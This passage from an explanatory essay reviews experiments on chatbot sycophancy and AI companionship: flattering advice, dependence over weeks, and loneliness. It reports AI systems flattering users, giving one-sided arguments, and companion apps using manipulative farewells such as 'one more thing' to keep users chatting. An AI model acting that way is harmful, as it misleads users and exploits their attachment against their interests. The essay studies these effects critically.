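In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. They had also sought out quarrels in which a reasonable person could take either side. Someone who felt less in the right after talking to the condemning version may therefore have been misled as well.

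The reported differences imply that people rated themselves about 5.2 out of 7 for being in the right after the flattering version and about 4.2 after the condemning one. If people would have rated themselves 4.2 without talking to a chatbot, flattery caused the whole difference. If they would have rated themselves 5.2, which is plausible for people who have just told their own side of a story, flattery changed nothing and the condemnation caused the whole difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

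Without special instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users' actions in the same conversations at rates close to the flattering version's. The experiment is therefore good evidence that harsher advice would make people more willing to apologise than the advice chatbots were giving at the time, but it is not evidence that those chatbots made people less willing to apologise than they would have been on their own.

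### With and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann included the missing group. In March 2026, about 1,500 American adults each faced ten of 30 decision problems. The problems came from an earlier study by other economists, so the two researchers couldn't pick ones that suited a hypothesis. Some had right answers, such as working out a tax bill, while others depended on taste or conscience, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Most of the 30 problems involved real money.

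For each problem, people first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or talked for about three minutes with a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one with an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning. Each person faced three or four problems under each of these three conditions.

If sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already lean, people with opposite leanings should end up further apart. Without a chatbot, their decisions differed by about 1.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and the two sides moved by similar amounts. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 problems. The only problem with even marginal evidence of a wider gap was about how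 much people would pay for two bags of coffee. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the gap would grow.

The ordinary chatbot was still sycophantic. On average, 62 per cent of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning, and it flattered people more than it criticised them in all 30 problems. But it also raised opposing arguments and useful facts. On problems with right answers, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to it than with no chatbot.

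Convergence isn't an improvement in itself, because a chatbot that gave everyone the same bad advice would also make their decisions more alike. The smaller errors are better evidence that the chatbot helped, but this evidence covers only the problems with right answers. On the other problems, people became more confident that they had decided well, though flattery could also cause that.

The more sycophantic chatbot, which supported the user's leaning with 77 per cent of its arguments, left the gap between the two sides about as wide as it was with no chatbot. Across problems and chatbots, each extra percentage point of supporting arguments was associated with about 0.011 standard deviations less convergence. If that pattern continued below 62 per cent, a chatbot that raised equal numbers of arguments for each side would narrow the gap by about 0.35 standard deviations instead of 0.22. Conlon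 and Schwardmann didn't test such a chatbot, but the estimate suggests that an ordinary chatbot can be better than no advice and worse than balanced advice, as in the example of the shop owners.

### Users who expect the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence with a model in which two users with different starting views consult the same AI, which has useful evidence but slants its answer towards each user's view. Users who know how large the slant usually is can correct for it.

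Suppose two people are deciding how much of $100 to put into shares. Ann leans towards $80 and Ben towards $20. The AI's evidence supports $50, but the AI moves its answer $10 towards each user's view, so it recommends $60 to Ann and $40 to Ben. Each person averages their own view with what they think the AI's evidence supports. If they expect the slant, both infer that the evidence supports $50. Ann then settles on $65 and Ben on $35, and the gap between them falls from $60 to $30.

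Naive users take the advice at face value. Ann then averages $80 and $60 to get $70, while Ben gets $30. Their gap is $40, so they still converge, but less than users who expect the slant. In this example, naive users move apart only when the slant is more than $30, because the AI then recommends a more extreme choice than they had in mind.

A sudden increase in sycophancy has a similar effect on experienced users. If the slant rises to $20 while Ann and Ben still subtract $10, their gap is again $40. Once they learn the new slant, the gap returns to $30. A sudden switch to a balanced AI would also mislead them. It would recommend $50 to both, but they would still subtract the old slant, and the gap would shrink to $20. Some of the extra convergence that a balanced chatbot seems to produce could therefore be overcorrection.

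Two findings fit the model. The more sycophantic chatbot, which presumably went beyond what people were used to, produced less convergence. And people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less, as expected if people learn about the slant from experience. But frequent users also differ in other ways, and they found the conversations more useful. People showed no sign of learning during the experiment, since neither chatbot's effect changed noticeably over the ten problems. However, they had little chance to learn, because they used each chatbot only three or four times and didn't know which one they had.

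The model describes averages, so it is compatible with the rare delusional spirals that Chandra and colleagues found even in simulated users who correct for sycophancy. A three-minute conversation is also too short for much of a spiral to develop. Measuring effects that build up slowly takes longer studies, such as the three-week one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*.

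### One-sided facts and pleasant validation

Political arguments are a harder test for a chatbot than tax bills, because people's opinions are often part of their identity. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, people discussed gun control with an ordinary chatbot, one told to validate their views, or one told to question them. A control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs instead. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

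Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. Conlon and Schwardmann note, however, that the ordinary chatbots had no effect on political attitudes. This fits their own finding that people cope better with the usual amount of sycophancy than with more of it.

A person may have good reasons for a strong view on abortion, so more extreme attitudes aren't necessarily worse. The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is better evidence of a mistake, because a short chat about politics gives people no reason to rate their intelligence higher.

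In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated two parts of sycophancy. Some chatbots supplied facts about the topic, and others only validated people's views or disagreed with them. One-sided facts accounted for the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for the enjoyment. People may therefore enjoy the validation in a sycophantic reply and be misled by its one-sided facts.

The other experiments support the same conclusion. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's decisions better than the chatbot's agreement did, and flattery predicted them least. When Cheng and colleagues changed the tone of the advice, its influence did not change. Their sycophantic chatbot seldom prompted people to consider the other person's point of view. A company could probably give users both sides of the argument and keep most of the warmth they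 enjoy.

### How much agreement people want

Naveed and Fain tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one told to be mildly sycophantic and one told to be strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the version with no special instructions, 45 per cent for the mildly sycophantic one and 9 per cent for the strongly sycophantic one. All four had about the same knowledge, scoring 53 or 54 per cent on a general test with no user pressing them.

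In one of their studies, 200 people each discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. The accuracy-first version was less agreeable than the ordinary one and scored lower on a five-point scale for both satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). The two sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary one on respect, satisfaction or trust.

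Conlon and Schwardmann found that people slightly disliked extra sycophancy. After each conversation, people said whether they wanted the same chatbot again, knowing that for 1 per cent of participants one of these choices would count. About 65 per cent wanted the same one, and the figure was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic chatbot. People also found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. These differences are tiny, and the difference in choices is only marginally significant. The underlying model made more difference, as people wanted GPT-5.2 again 5.6 percentage points more often than the older GPT-4o.

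The preferences look contradictory until one sees which chatbots people were comparing.

| Study | More agreeable chatbot | Less agreeable chatbot | Which did people prefer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Justifies the user's actions | Condemns them | More agreeable |
| Rathje and colleagues | Validates the user's views | Challenges them | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary | Puts accuracy first | More agreeable |
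| Naveed and Fain | Instructed to be sycophantic | Ordinary | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Builds confidence in the user's leaning | Ordinary | Less agreeable, slightly |

People seem to want only a limited amount of validation. Approval rises as a chatbot goes from condemning to agreeable, levels off at about the sycophancy of ordinary chatbots, and may fall slightly beyond that. The experiments measured sycophancy in different ways, so they don't show exactly where approval peaks. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as how much it agreed, so people may have disliked the way the accuracy-first version expressed disagreement more than the disagreement itself.

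A peak in approval limits how far user demand will push companies towards flattery, but the level at the peak may not be good for users. In the earlier model's terms, approval measures decision value, and true value may peak at a lower level of sycophancy. If people most like a chatbot that supports them with 62 per cent of its arguments but decide best with one that supports them with 50 per cent, there is still an internality.

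Naveed and Fain also looked for harm and found little. People changed their opinions about equally often whichever version they talked to. The accuracy-first version reduced people's confidence in 14 per cent of discussions, against 4 per cent for the ordinary one, but the evidence for a difference among the four versions was borderline. In the email study, which had 198 participants, people who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic version, but their emails were no better. Feedback improved the emails by an average of 0.30 points on a five-point scale. The study couldn't rule out differences of around 0.15 points, half the average improvement, between the ordinary version and the others. Complaining about the wrong headphones is also an easy task that most people can do well enough with a flattering assistant.

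### Why the results differ

Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared having a chatbot with having none. This difference explains much of the disagreement between their results, which could both be correct for the same product.

The subject of the conversation probably matters too. A chatbot has a lot of information about tax, so it can correct a user even while flattering them. When a user asks about a quarrel, it usually has only their account to go on, so its slant towards the user shapes more of the advice. Conlon and Schwardmann found similar convergence on moral and non-moral problems, but their moral problems mostly involved small sums and strangers. Deciding whether to send a stranger $1 threatens a person's self-image less than admitting they hurt their sister. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm in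 matters closer to people's identity.

Their participants asked for a chatbot less often on moral problems than on others. That may not limit the danger outside the experiment, because nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked an AI for relationship advice, according to a survey that Cheng and colleagues cite.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do, and someone who says they won't apologise may still do so later. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made decisions that could affect their pay. The amount of sycophancy is harder to compare because Cheng and colleagues counted endorsements of an action, while Conlon and Schwardmann counted arguments on each side. A chatbot can endorse an action while raising several arguments against it.

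One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would recruit pairs of people who had recently quarrelled, such as couples or flatmates, and ask each person privately what share of the blame was theirs. If each accepts 30 per cent, the remaining 40 per cent is unclaimed. The researchers would then randomly assign each pair either to write about the quarrel without AI or to talk separately to an ordinary chatbot, a balanced one or one that always takes the user's side. All the chatbots would use the same tone. Afterwards, each person would answer the blame question again. The unclaimed share would grow if the advice made the two people's accounts differ more and shrink if it made them differ less, whether or not they liked the advice. Two people can agree on the wrong split, so the researchers would also ask each person a week later whether the other had apologised or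 tried to make amends.

The same people would work on a paid tax problem with the same kind of help. They would then choose which chatbot to use for another tax problem, knowing that the choice would count. If the ordinary chatbot reduced tax errors but increased unclaimed blame compared with writing alone, the subject of the conversation would explain much of the disagreement. If it reduced both, the harm that Cheng and colleagues measured probably came from comparing flattery with condemnation. If the balanced chatbot did best on both but people chose the ordinary one, they would be choosing a behaviour that left them worse off.

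## Testing companionship and steady affirmation over weeks of use

Some harms need many conversations to develop. Someone who spends a hundred evenings with a companion app may lose a friend as a result, though a single evening does little harm. People may get used to feeling understood without effort and start to find their friends hard work. They can also keep using the app out of habit even as they enjoy it less. A trial that lasts weeks can detect these changes, and can also show whether people slowly come to value a chatbot that seemed dull at first.

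### Liking, wanting and benefit

Researchers can test for dependence by tracking, over several weeks, how much people like each conversation and how strongly they want more. In the earlier model, wanting is part of decision value because it gets people to open the app, while liking is part of true value. If wanting grows as liking fades, the bias is growing because decision value is rising relative to true value.

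Researchers also need to measure whether users' lives improve, because novelty wears off in good marriages and friendships too, even as attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues note that healthy relationships continue to bring benefits as they mature. Similarly, someone who enjoys the gym less each month but keeps going isn't dependent if the exercise keeps them well.

### Setting the dose of friendliness

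Kirk and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind between April and June 2025. They used a steering vector to vary how strongly an AI sought a relationship. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer before choosing its next word. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the model's own at one layer. If the model's numbers are *a* and the vector is *s*, the steered model continues from *a* + λ*s*, where λ sets the strength of the steering.

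To find the vector, *s*, they collected about 16,000 examples that paired a friendly reply with a detached one. They adjusted *s* until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the detached ones more likely. They then applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download, at five doses from −1 (coldest) through 0 (the model's usual behaviour) to +1 (friendliest).

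Telling the AI to be friendly or cold would have been simpler, but participants could have undone the instruction. When simulated users asked an AI to change its manner, models that followed instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points.

Higher doses of the vector made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9 to 88.6 per cent over a slightly wider range of doses than the trials used. The trials therefore can't separate the effects of a friendlier AI from those of a more sycophantic one.

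In the main trial, 2,028 British participants signed up to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 British participants had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. In both trials, the researchers randomly assigned the dose, whether the AI remembered earlier conversations, and whether people discussed their emotional and personal lives or British government policy. Memory made little difference to most results.

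### A month with a friendlier AI

The main comparisons are between the two friendly doses and the two cold ones. After the first conversation, people rated the friendly AI 11 points more engaging than the cold AI on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Over those 19 sessions, ratings of the friendly AI fell by about 3 points (0.17 a session) and ratings of the cold AI rose by about 4 (0.19 a session), so just over half of the change came from higher ratings of the cold AI. People never found the friendly AI significantly more helpful.

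To measure wanting, the researchers asked people each Friday how strongly they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. They call this sadness separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with the friendly AI, and it rose by 1.9 points a week across all doses, slightly faster at friendlier ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. People also felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, and faster so at friendlier doses, whereas one would expect people in a deepening friendship to feel more understood.

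A friendliness dose of 0.5 produced the most engagement, the strongest attachment and the greatest interest in future AI companionship, while a dose of 1 put some people off. Models released in 2025 averaged about 0.3 on the same scale, which is close to the dose with the strongest effects.

Because people can misreport their feelings, the study also gave participants a choice. At the end, they learned that the servers would shut down, and could either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, but 44 per cent chose to do it. They had much higher separation distress than those who finished immediately (65.6 against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as after a single session, which implies a single-session rate of about 28 per cent.

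However, a goodbye is an imperfect measure of attachment. The coldest AI also received many goodbyes, so the friendly and cold doses did not differ significantly on average. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest AI, 15.8 per cent felt more negative towards it afterwards, against 2.0 to 3.5 per cent at the other doses. Some people may have said goodbye to give the unfriendly AI one last chance.

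Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their own liking and separation distress rose or fell over the month.

| Liking | Separation distress | Researchers' name for the pattern | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | Aligned engagement | 45.2% |
| Rose | Fell | Satiation | 13.8% |
| Fell | Fell | Aligned disengagement | 18.1% |
| Fell | Rose | Dependency | 23.0% |

People were sorted only by the direction of each change, so the last row includes anyone who enjoyed the AI even slightly less and felt even slightly sadder at the end. It therefore doesn't show that nearly a quarter of people became dependent. Some may also have been sad to finish a paid study, which 93 per cent said they enjoyed. The comparison between groups is more informative. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a friendly AI instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who discussed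 emotional topics with a friendly AI instead of policy with a cold one.

The friendly AI improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the cold one, though this advantage shrank over the month. It did not improve their emotional or social health, which the researchers scored by combining standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social ties. The friendly and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (margin of error ±0.05) and 0.04 in social health (±0.06). This is good evidence that a month of extra friendliness does little to help or harm the average adult's emotional or social health.

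The comparison group had a cold AI, so the result doesn't show whether having a friendly AI is better than having none. People in the single-session trial went a month without the study's AI, which allows a rough comparison. Those who had discussed their feelings for a month had about the same emotional health as the single-session group, and those who had discussed government policy had slightly better emotional health. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have replaced something more useful. But people were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so other differences could explain the result.

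After a month of repeated sessions, the friendly AI had increased people's interest in future AI companionship by 5.8 points and their belief that AI systems are really conscious by 4.9 points. A single session had no significant effect on either.

### Three weeks of affirmation

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five studies, with 3,075 people in total, that tested affirmation separately from most other features of friendliness. All the chatbots had the same instructions about tone. The sycophantic one supported the user's views, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides. Because models tend to agree with users, the researchers had a second AI remove any remaining validation from the neutral one's replies.

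In the first study, 228 people rated what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem. They valued care and recognition much more from someone close to them than from an AI. But when another 391 people discussed a problem with one of the chatbots in the second study, the sycophantic one gave them more care and recognition than the neutral one did, though not noticeably better information. In the third study, with 592 people, the sycophantic AI made people expect to need more effort with those closest to them, and made them more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations).

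People who feel they have talked enough might stop confiding in their friends. The fourth study looked for this effect in 1,364 people over three weeks. Three groups had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and a fourth group had none. The researchers chose topics where validation could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People who used the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, although they did not spend less time with others. They also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family. Their lower satisfaction seems to come from comparing other people with the AI. The neutral group felt that other people understood them better than the AI did, by 0.56 points, while in the sycophantic group this gap was 0.13.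 The narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41 per cent of the difference in satisfaction, but the researchers could not randomly assign people to feel understood, so it may not have caused the difference.

The satisfaction result calls for caution, partly because the researchers had listed it in advance as exploratory. Of the study's four main outcomes, only the preference for AI advice changed significantly. The sycophantic AI group did not differ significantly from the neutral group in how understood they felt by other humans, how humble they were about their opinions, or how far above average they rated themselves. The group without an AI filled in only the first and last surveys, so its answers can't show whether the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction during the trial or the neutral one raised it.

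An extra experiment with 1,099 people examined the kind of quarrel that Cheng and colleagues studied. A single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI did. This strengthens the suspicion that much of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from comparing a flattering AI with a condemning one.

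People also felt slightly better understood by the sycophantic AI as the weeks went on, whereas in Kirk and colleagues' trial that feeling declined. The two studies used different models, topics and schedules, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Affirmation may lose its appeal more slowly than simulated friendship because each new dilemma gives the AI something new to affirm. If so, liking and wanting would take longer to diverge, and the test for dependence would not detect harm caused by making other people seem worse.

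In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without labels, and said which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. This result is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people slightly disliked extra sycophancy, because that study used an ordinary chatbot for comparison, whereas the neutral chatbot here was stripped of validation. People also chose after only three exchanges with each chatbot, and Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that a warm manner has its greatest advantage early on.

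### What companion apps say when users leave

De Freitas and colleagues repeated their farewell experiment with 1,160 people who had chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes. The promise of "one more thing" again kept people chatting much longer than a polite goodbye did. The length of the earlier chat made no difference, so the tactic doesn't depend on a relationship. After the longer chat, the promise raised curiosity from 52 to 68 points out of 100 but left enjoyment at about 57.

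The tactic also appears quickly. The researchers' simulated users exchanged only four pairs of messages with each app before leaving, and the share of manipulative replies was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai. The most common approach was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

About 43 per cent of the people who kept writing after a manipulative farewell replied politely, and one reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". The experiments can't show what happens after months of such farewells. Users may learn that the chatbot's "one more thing" is never worth hearing, or they may find it harder to leave as they grow attached. A trial could test this by randomly assigning new subscribers to polite or manipulative farewells for three months, then recording how long they spent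 on the app and whether they were glad they had stayed.

### Relief from loneliness

Companions can also reduce loneliness. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after people spent 15 minutes on different activities.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
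| Talking to an AI they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as a stranger did. The groups were small, partly because half of the recruits failed comprehension checks, but a later experiment with 1,381 people also found a benefit. In that experiment, loneliness fell 8.7 points after a conversation with a caring companion and 2.1 points after one with an unemotional assistant running on the same model. The difference came mainly from people feeling heard. Relationship-seeking behaviour therefore gives users some of what they want from it.

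People in the 15-minute experiment also expected less relief from the AI than they got. Their decision value was below true value, so the bias was negative. A lonely person who has never tried an AI companion may be wrong to avoid it, even if some regular users are wrong to keep going back.

In a seven-day experiment, chatting with an AI companion seems to have relieved loneliness only temporarily. Users' loneliness averaged 36.6 before each day's chat and 30.7 after it. But loneliness also fell over the week in a control group that only answered questions about it. The control group averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the second, third and fifth days, so the companion's users seem to have started each day about as lonely as people without one.

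Trials that compare companions with other daily activities support this reading. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 new university students each texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only texting another student reduced loneliness, and the AI did no better than the journal. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial, told 404 Media that people do feel better right after talking to a chatbot.

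*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. Many harmless pastimes are habit-forming, so people's repeated use of a companion is weak evidence of harm without a comparison like this one.

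### How much people choose to use

In most of these trials, the researchers largely decided how often people talked to the AI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave participants more choice. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and average use ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

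People who used ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This is weaker evidence that heavy use does harm than it is often taken to be, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and people whose month was going badly may have talked to ChatGPT more. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

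The differences between the assigned groups are more reliable, and a more human AI did not consistently create more dependence. At equal amounts of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than freely chosen ones, but also less dependent. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence, which suggests that people can come to rely on a chatbot for decisions as well as company.

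Researchers can study the effects of AI use that people chose for themselves by paying them to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned them to stop for one day or two weeks. Because everyone had agreed to stop, the two groups should have been similar at the start. The longer break made people less lonely and more sociable.

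This is some of the best evidence that everyday AI use can displace human contact, but we can learn little from it about companionship, because only 3.2 per cent of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. People may have asked colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from ChatGPT, and a candid assistant would displace those requests as much as a flattering one. Participants also knew they had given up AI, so they may have made a special effort to see friends.

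Studies that follow people for a year are longer but provide weaker evidence of cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Continued AI companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times in a year and found a link in both directions between chatbot use and loneliness. Folk compared chatbots to "social junk food" in an interview with 404 Media, but warned that other changes in people's lives could have increased both chatbot use and loneliness.

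### What users describe

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. Of the 197 that mentioned symptoms, 55 per cent described constant preoccupation with the chatbot, 32 per cent described conflict with work, study or other activities, and 23 per cent described failed attempts to cut down. One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and felt physical discomfort when doing anything else.

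The largest group, with 125 cases, was absorbed in interactive stories. Another 86 had formed a friendship or romance with a chatbot, and 13 compulsively asked questions. The friendship and romance group came closest to the pattern of wanting without lasting benefit. One user knew the companion wasn't real and cried over the time spent on it, but went back because it felt good, then felt lonely again. Another, who had low self-esteem, described being hooked on the chatbot's constant compliments. But the story-writers seem to have been drawn by the freedom to create any plot or character, so making the chatbot less affectionate might not help them.

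*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers. The posts described comfort and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations, as well as lost friendships and neglected schoolwork. Teenagers who knew that the companion was artificial still felt guilt, obligation and grief towards it. They would have learned nothing new from a notice saying "this is an AI", so their problem doesn't seem to be that the product's quality was hidden from them.

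Neither study can show how common dependence is. Shen and colleagues looked for posts with words like "addiction" and "hooked", and Namvarpour and colleagues' search favoured posts that combined attachment with distress, so contented users were unlikely to appear in either. An AI model guessed which posters were teenagers, and in a check of 1,000 posts it missed about a quarter of those that should have counted. The posts are more useful for deciding what a trial should measure. For example, few trials have counted how often people delete a companion app and reinstall it.

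### Judging a trial that lasts weeks

Most of the effects are small. Satisfaction with social life, for example, differed by 0.2 standard deviations. This means that if one person is picked at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic AI will be the less satisfied about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Nobody would notice such a change in a friend, but it could matter across hundreds of millions of users if it lasts, and a three-week trial is too short to show whether it grows or fades.

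Dropout can create a false effect or hide a real one. If a companion reduces loneliness by 10 points for 50 of its 100 users and does nothing for the others, the average benefit is 5 points. If 20 of the users it doesn't help then drop out, the average among the remaining 80 rises to 6.25. In the seven-day loneliness experiment, 23 per cent of the companion group dropped out, against 14 per cent of the control group, though the result held when the researchers included the dropouts. Kirk and colleagues lost only 9 per cent of participants, with no difference between doses. The year-long study of Character.AI users lost 63 per cent. The researchers made a statistical correction for this, but no correction can fully recover the outcomes of those who left.

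Nearly all the outcomes are self-reported, and someone who has talked to a chatbot for weeks can guess why they are being asked about loneliness. The goodbye choice and how long people stay after saying goodbye are harder to fake. Phone records could show how often people call their friends, and the friends could say whether the relationship has changed.

Assigning people to use a companion lets researchers test what that use causes, but it also changes who is being studied. Two-thirds of Kirk and colleagues' participants had not used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year. The study therefore tested the effects of giving ordinary adults a companion for ten minutes a day. People who seek one out may be lonelier and may use it for hours, so they could benefit more or be harmed more. A better trial would recruit people who have just signed up for a companion app, let them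 use it as much as they like, and randomly vary how strongly it seeks a relationship.

Even the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues could miss the worst harm, because it had only about 400 people at each dose. If a companion causes a severe breakdown in one user in 1,000, a group of that size has a 67 per cent chance of containing no such case (0.999 to the power of 400). If one did occur, and that person's wellbeing fell by two standard deviations, the group's average would fall by only 0.005 standard deviations, far too little to detect. But among 100 million users, the same rate would mean 100,000 breakdowns. To find such cases, researchers need hospital records, complaints and chat logs from very large numbers of users, and a comparison group to estimate how many would have happened anyway.

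## Deciding whether the user's choice is a mistake or a preference

Suppose a man writes short stories for pleasure and shows each one to an assistant that flatters him. His writing improves more slowly than it would with candid comments. A trial could prove that the flattery slows his progress, but this wouldn't show that he is making a mistake, because he may know about the effect and prefer the encouragement.

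In the earlier model, true value includes both pleasure and harm. If the praise gives the writer $12 of pleasure a month and the slower improvement costs him $8, the flattery is worth $4 to him and he is right to keep it. If he is about to leave his job to write full time, the same flattery could cost him far more than $12. Similarly, a lonely person may knowingly accept worse advice for an evening's relief. Researchers can measure the quality of the stories or the advice, but only the user knows how much of that quality is worth giving up for comfort. The main evidence of this is the user's choices, some of which may be mistaken.

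### Four marks of a reliable choice

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to learn from people's choices even when those choices conflict. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), who are critics of this kind of economics, describe the method in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. An analyst records what a person chose and any circumstances that might sway the person without changing what is on offer, such as the time of day or the order of the options. If the person picks the same option in all circumstances, the analyst treats it as better for them. If not, the analyst discards "suspect" choices, those made when something impairs the person's ability to take in information or act on their intentions. If the remaining choices, called the "welfare-relevant domain", still conflict, the method does not determine which option is better.

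Suppose a writer chooses a flattering assistant on the night a magazine rejects his work, and a candid one on a quiet Sunday after comparing the two. Together, these choices don't establish which assistant he prefers. If an analyst discards the first choice because the writer was too upset to think about the candid assistant's advantages, the remaining choice suggests that he prefers candour. That conclusion depends entirely on whether being upset is a good reason to discard a choice.

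Allcott and Sunstein make the method more practical by listing four marks of a choice that counts as evidence of true value:

- It is well informed.
- It is considered, meaning that the person has weighed every relevant aspect of the product.
- It is active, so the person has picked the option instead of merely leaving a default in place.
- It is a long-run choice, if the person is present-biased (gives extra weight to whatever comes immediately).

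To make a well-informed choice, the writer needs to know how this assistant treats his work. A researcher could show him the assistant praising both one of his best stories and one he knows is bad. He should also learn how flattery tends to affect other people's writing. Allcott and Sunstein warn that information can persuade people as well as inform them, so a frightening label would be a poor test. If he gives up the assistant after reading that flattery ruins lives, he may only be reacting to the label's tone.

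He may know all this and still not have considered whether he wants the praise. Perhaps he keeps the assistant because it is quick and corrects his spelling. If he used each version for a week and then wrote down what he would gain and lose by switching, his choice would be a considered one.

Many users never make an active choice about flattery, because the assistant flatters by default. Allcott and Sunstein cite research in which more employees joined a retirement savings plan when they had to choose whether to join than when they had to opt in. A company could likewise ask each user to pick a candid or a flattering manner before the first conversation. The users who protested when OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o did make an active choice, but their protest doesn't show how well they understood the model's effects on them.

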